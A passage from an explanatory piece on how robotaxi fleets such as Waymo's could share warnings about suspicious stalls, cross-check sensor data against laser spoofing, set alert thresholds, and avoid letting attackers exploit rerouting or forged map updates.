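Fleets already share information about the road. When a Waymo car detects roadworks, it updates its map and shares the change with the operations centre and the rest of the fleet in real time, according to a company description that Shen and colleagues cite. Waymo also responded to the April flood with changes to its maps and weather-related limits on where its cars could drive, which it applied to the whole fleet on the day of the incident.

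The same channel could carry a warning about a suspicious stall, so that other cars could take a different street. A second car could also help check the first one's data. A laser aimed at one robotaxi adds points only to that car's LiDAR data, so another robotaxi nearby would probably detect an empty lane. Comparing their data would not help against a roadside box that makes both planners stop, or a traffic light whose red lens appears lit in every camera's image. Zhang and colleagues add that defences based on agreement among vehicles depend on good communication and on whether the vehicles can trust each other's data.

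Repeated stalls in one place are stronger evidence of a local cause. Suppose a city has 10,000 junctions, each with an unexplained stall once every 100 days on average. If the stalls are independent, some junction will have two in one day about every two days, but three in one day only about once every 600 days. Chance would therefore rarely trigger an alert set for the third stall in a day, but three cars would already have stalled by then.

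Roadworks, a large crowd or a power cut can cause many stalls at once without any attack, and busy junctions have more stalls than quiet ones. The company would have to compare each junction with its own history and rule out known events.

Routing around a suspect location can also help the attacker. If one stall were enough to divert the fleet, a person with one laser could close a street to every robotaxi the company runs. Diverted cars could also crowd the next street. Shen and colleagues point out that the map-update channel is a possible target too, and a forged warning would close the street without a laser. These risks are a reason to let a warning expire unless new stalls or a visit to the site confirm it.

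Companies also make this kind of decision for much larger areas. After California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November, the company paused freeway driving across the United States (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). A nationwide pause is easier to justify for a fault in software that every car shares than for a suspected laser at one junction.

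Regulators could look for patterns across companies. California's new rules require data on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. If cars from several companies stall at the same junction, the cause is more likely to be something at the site than a flaw in one company's software.
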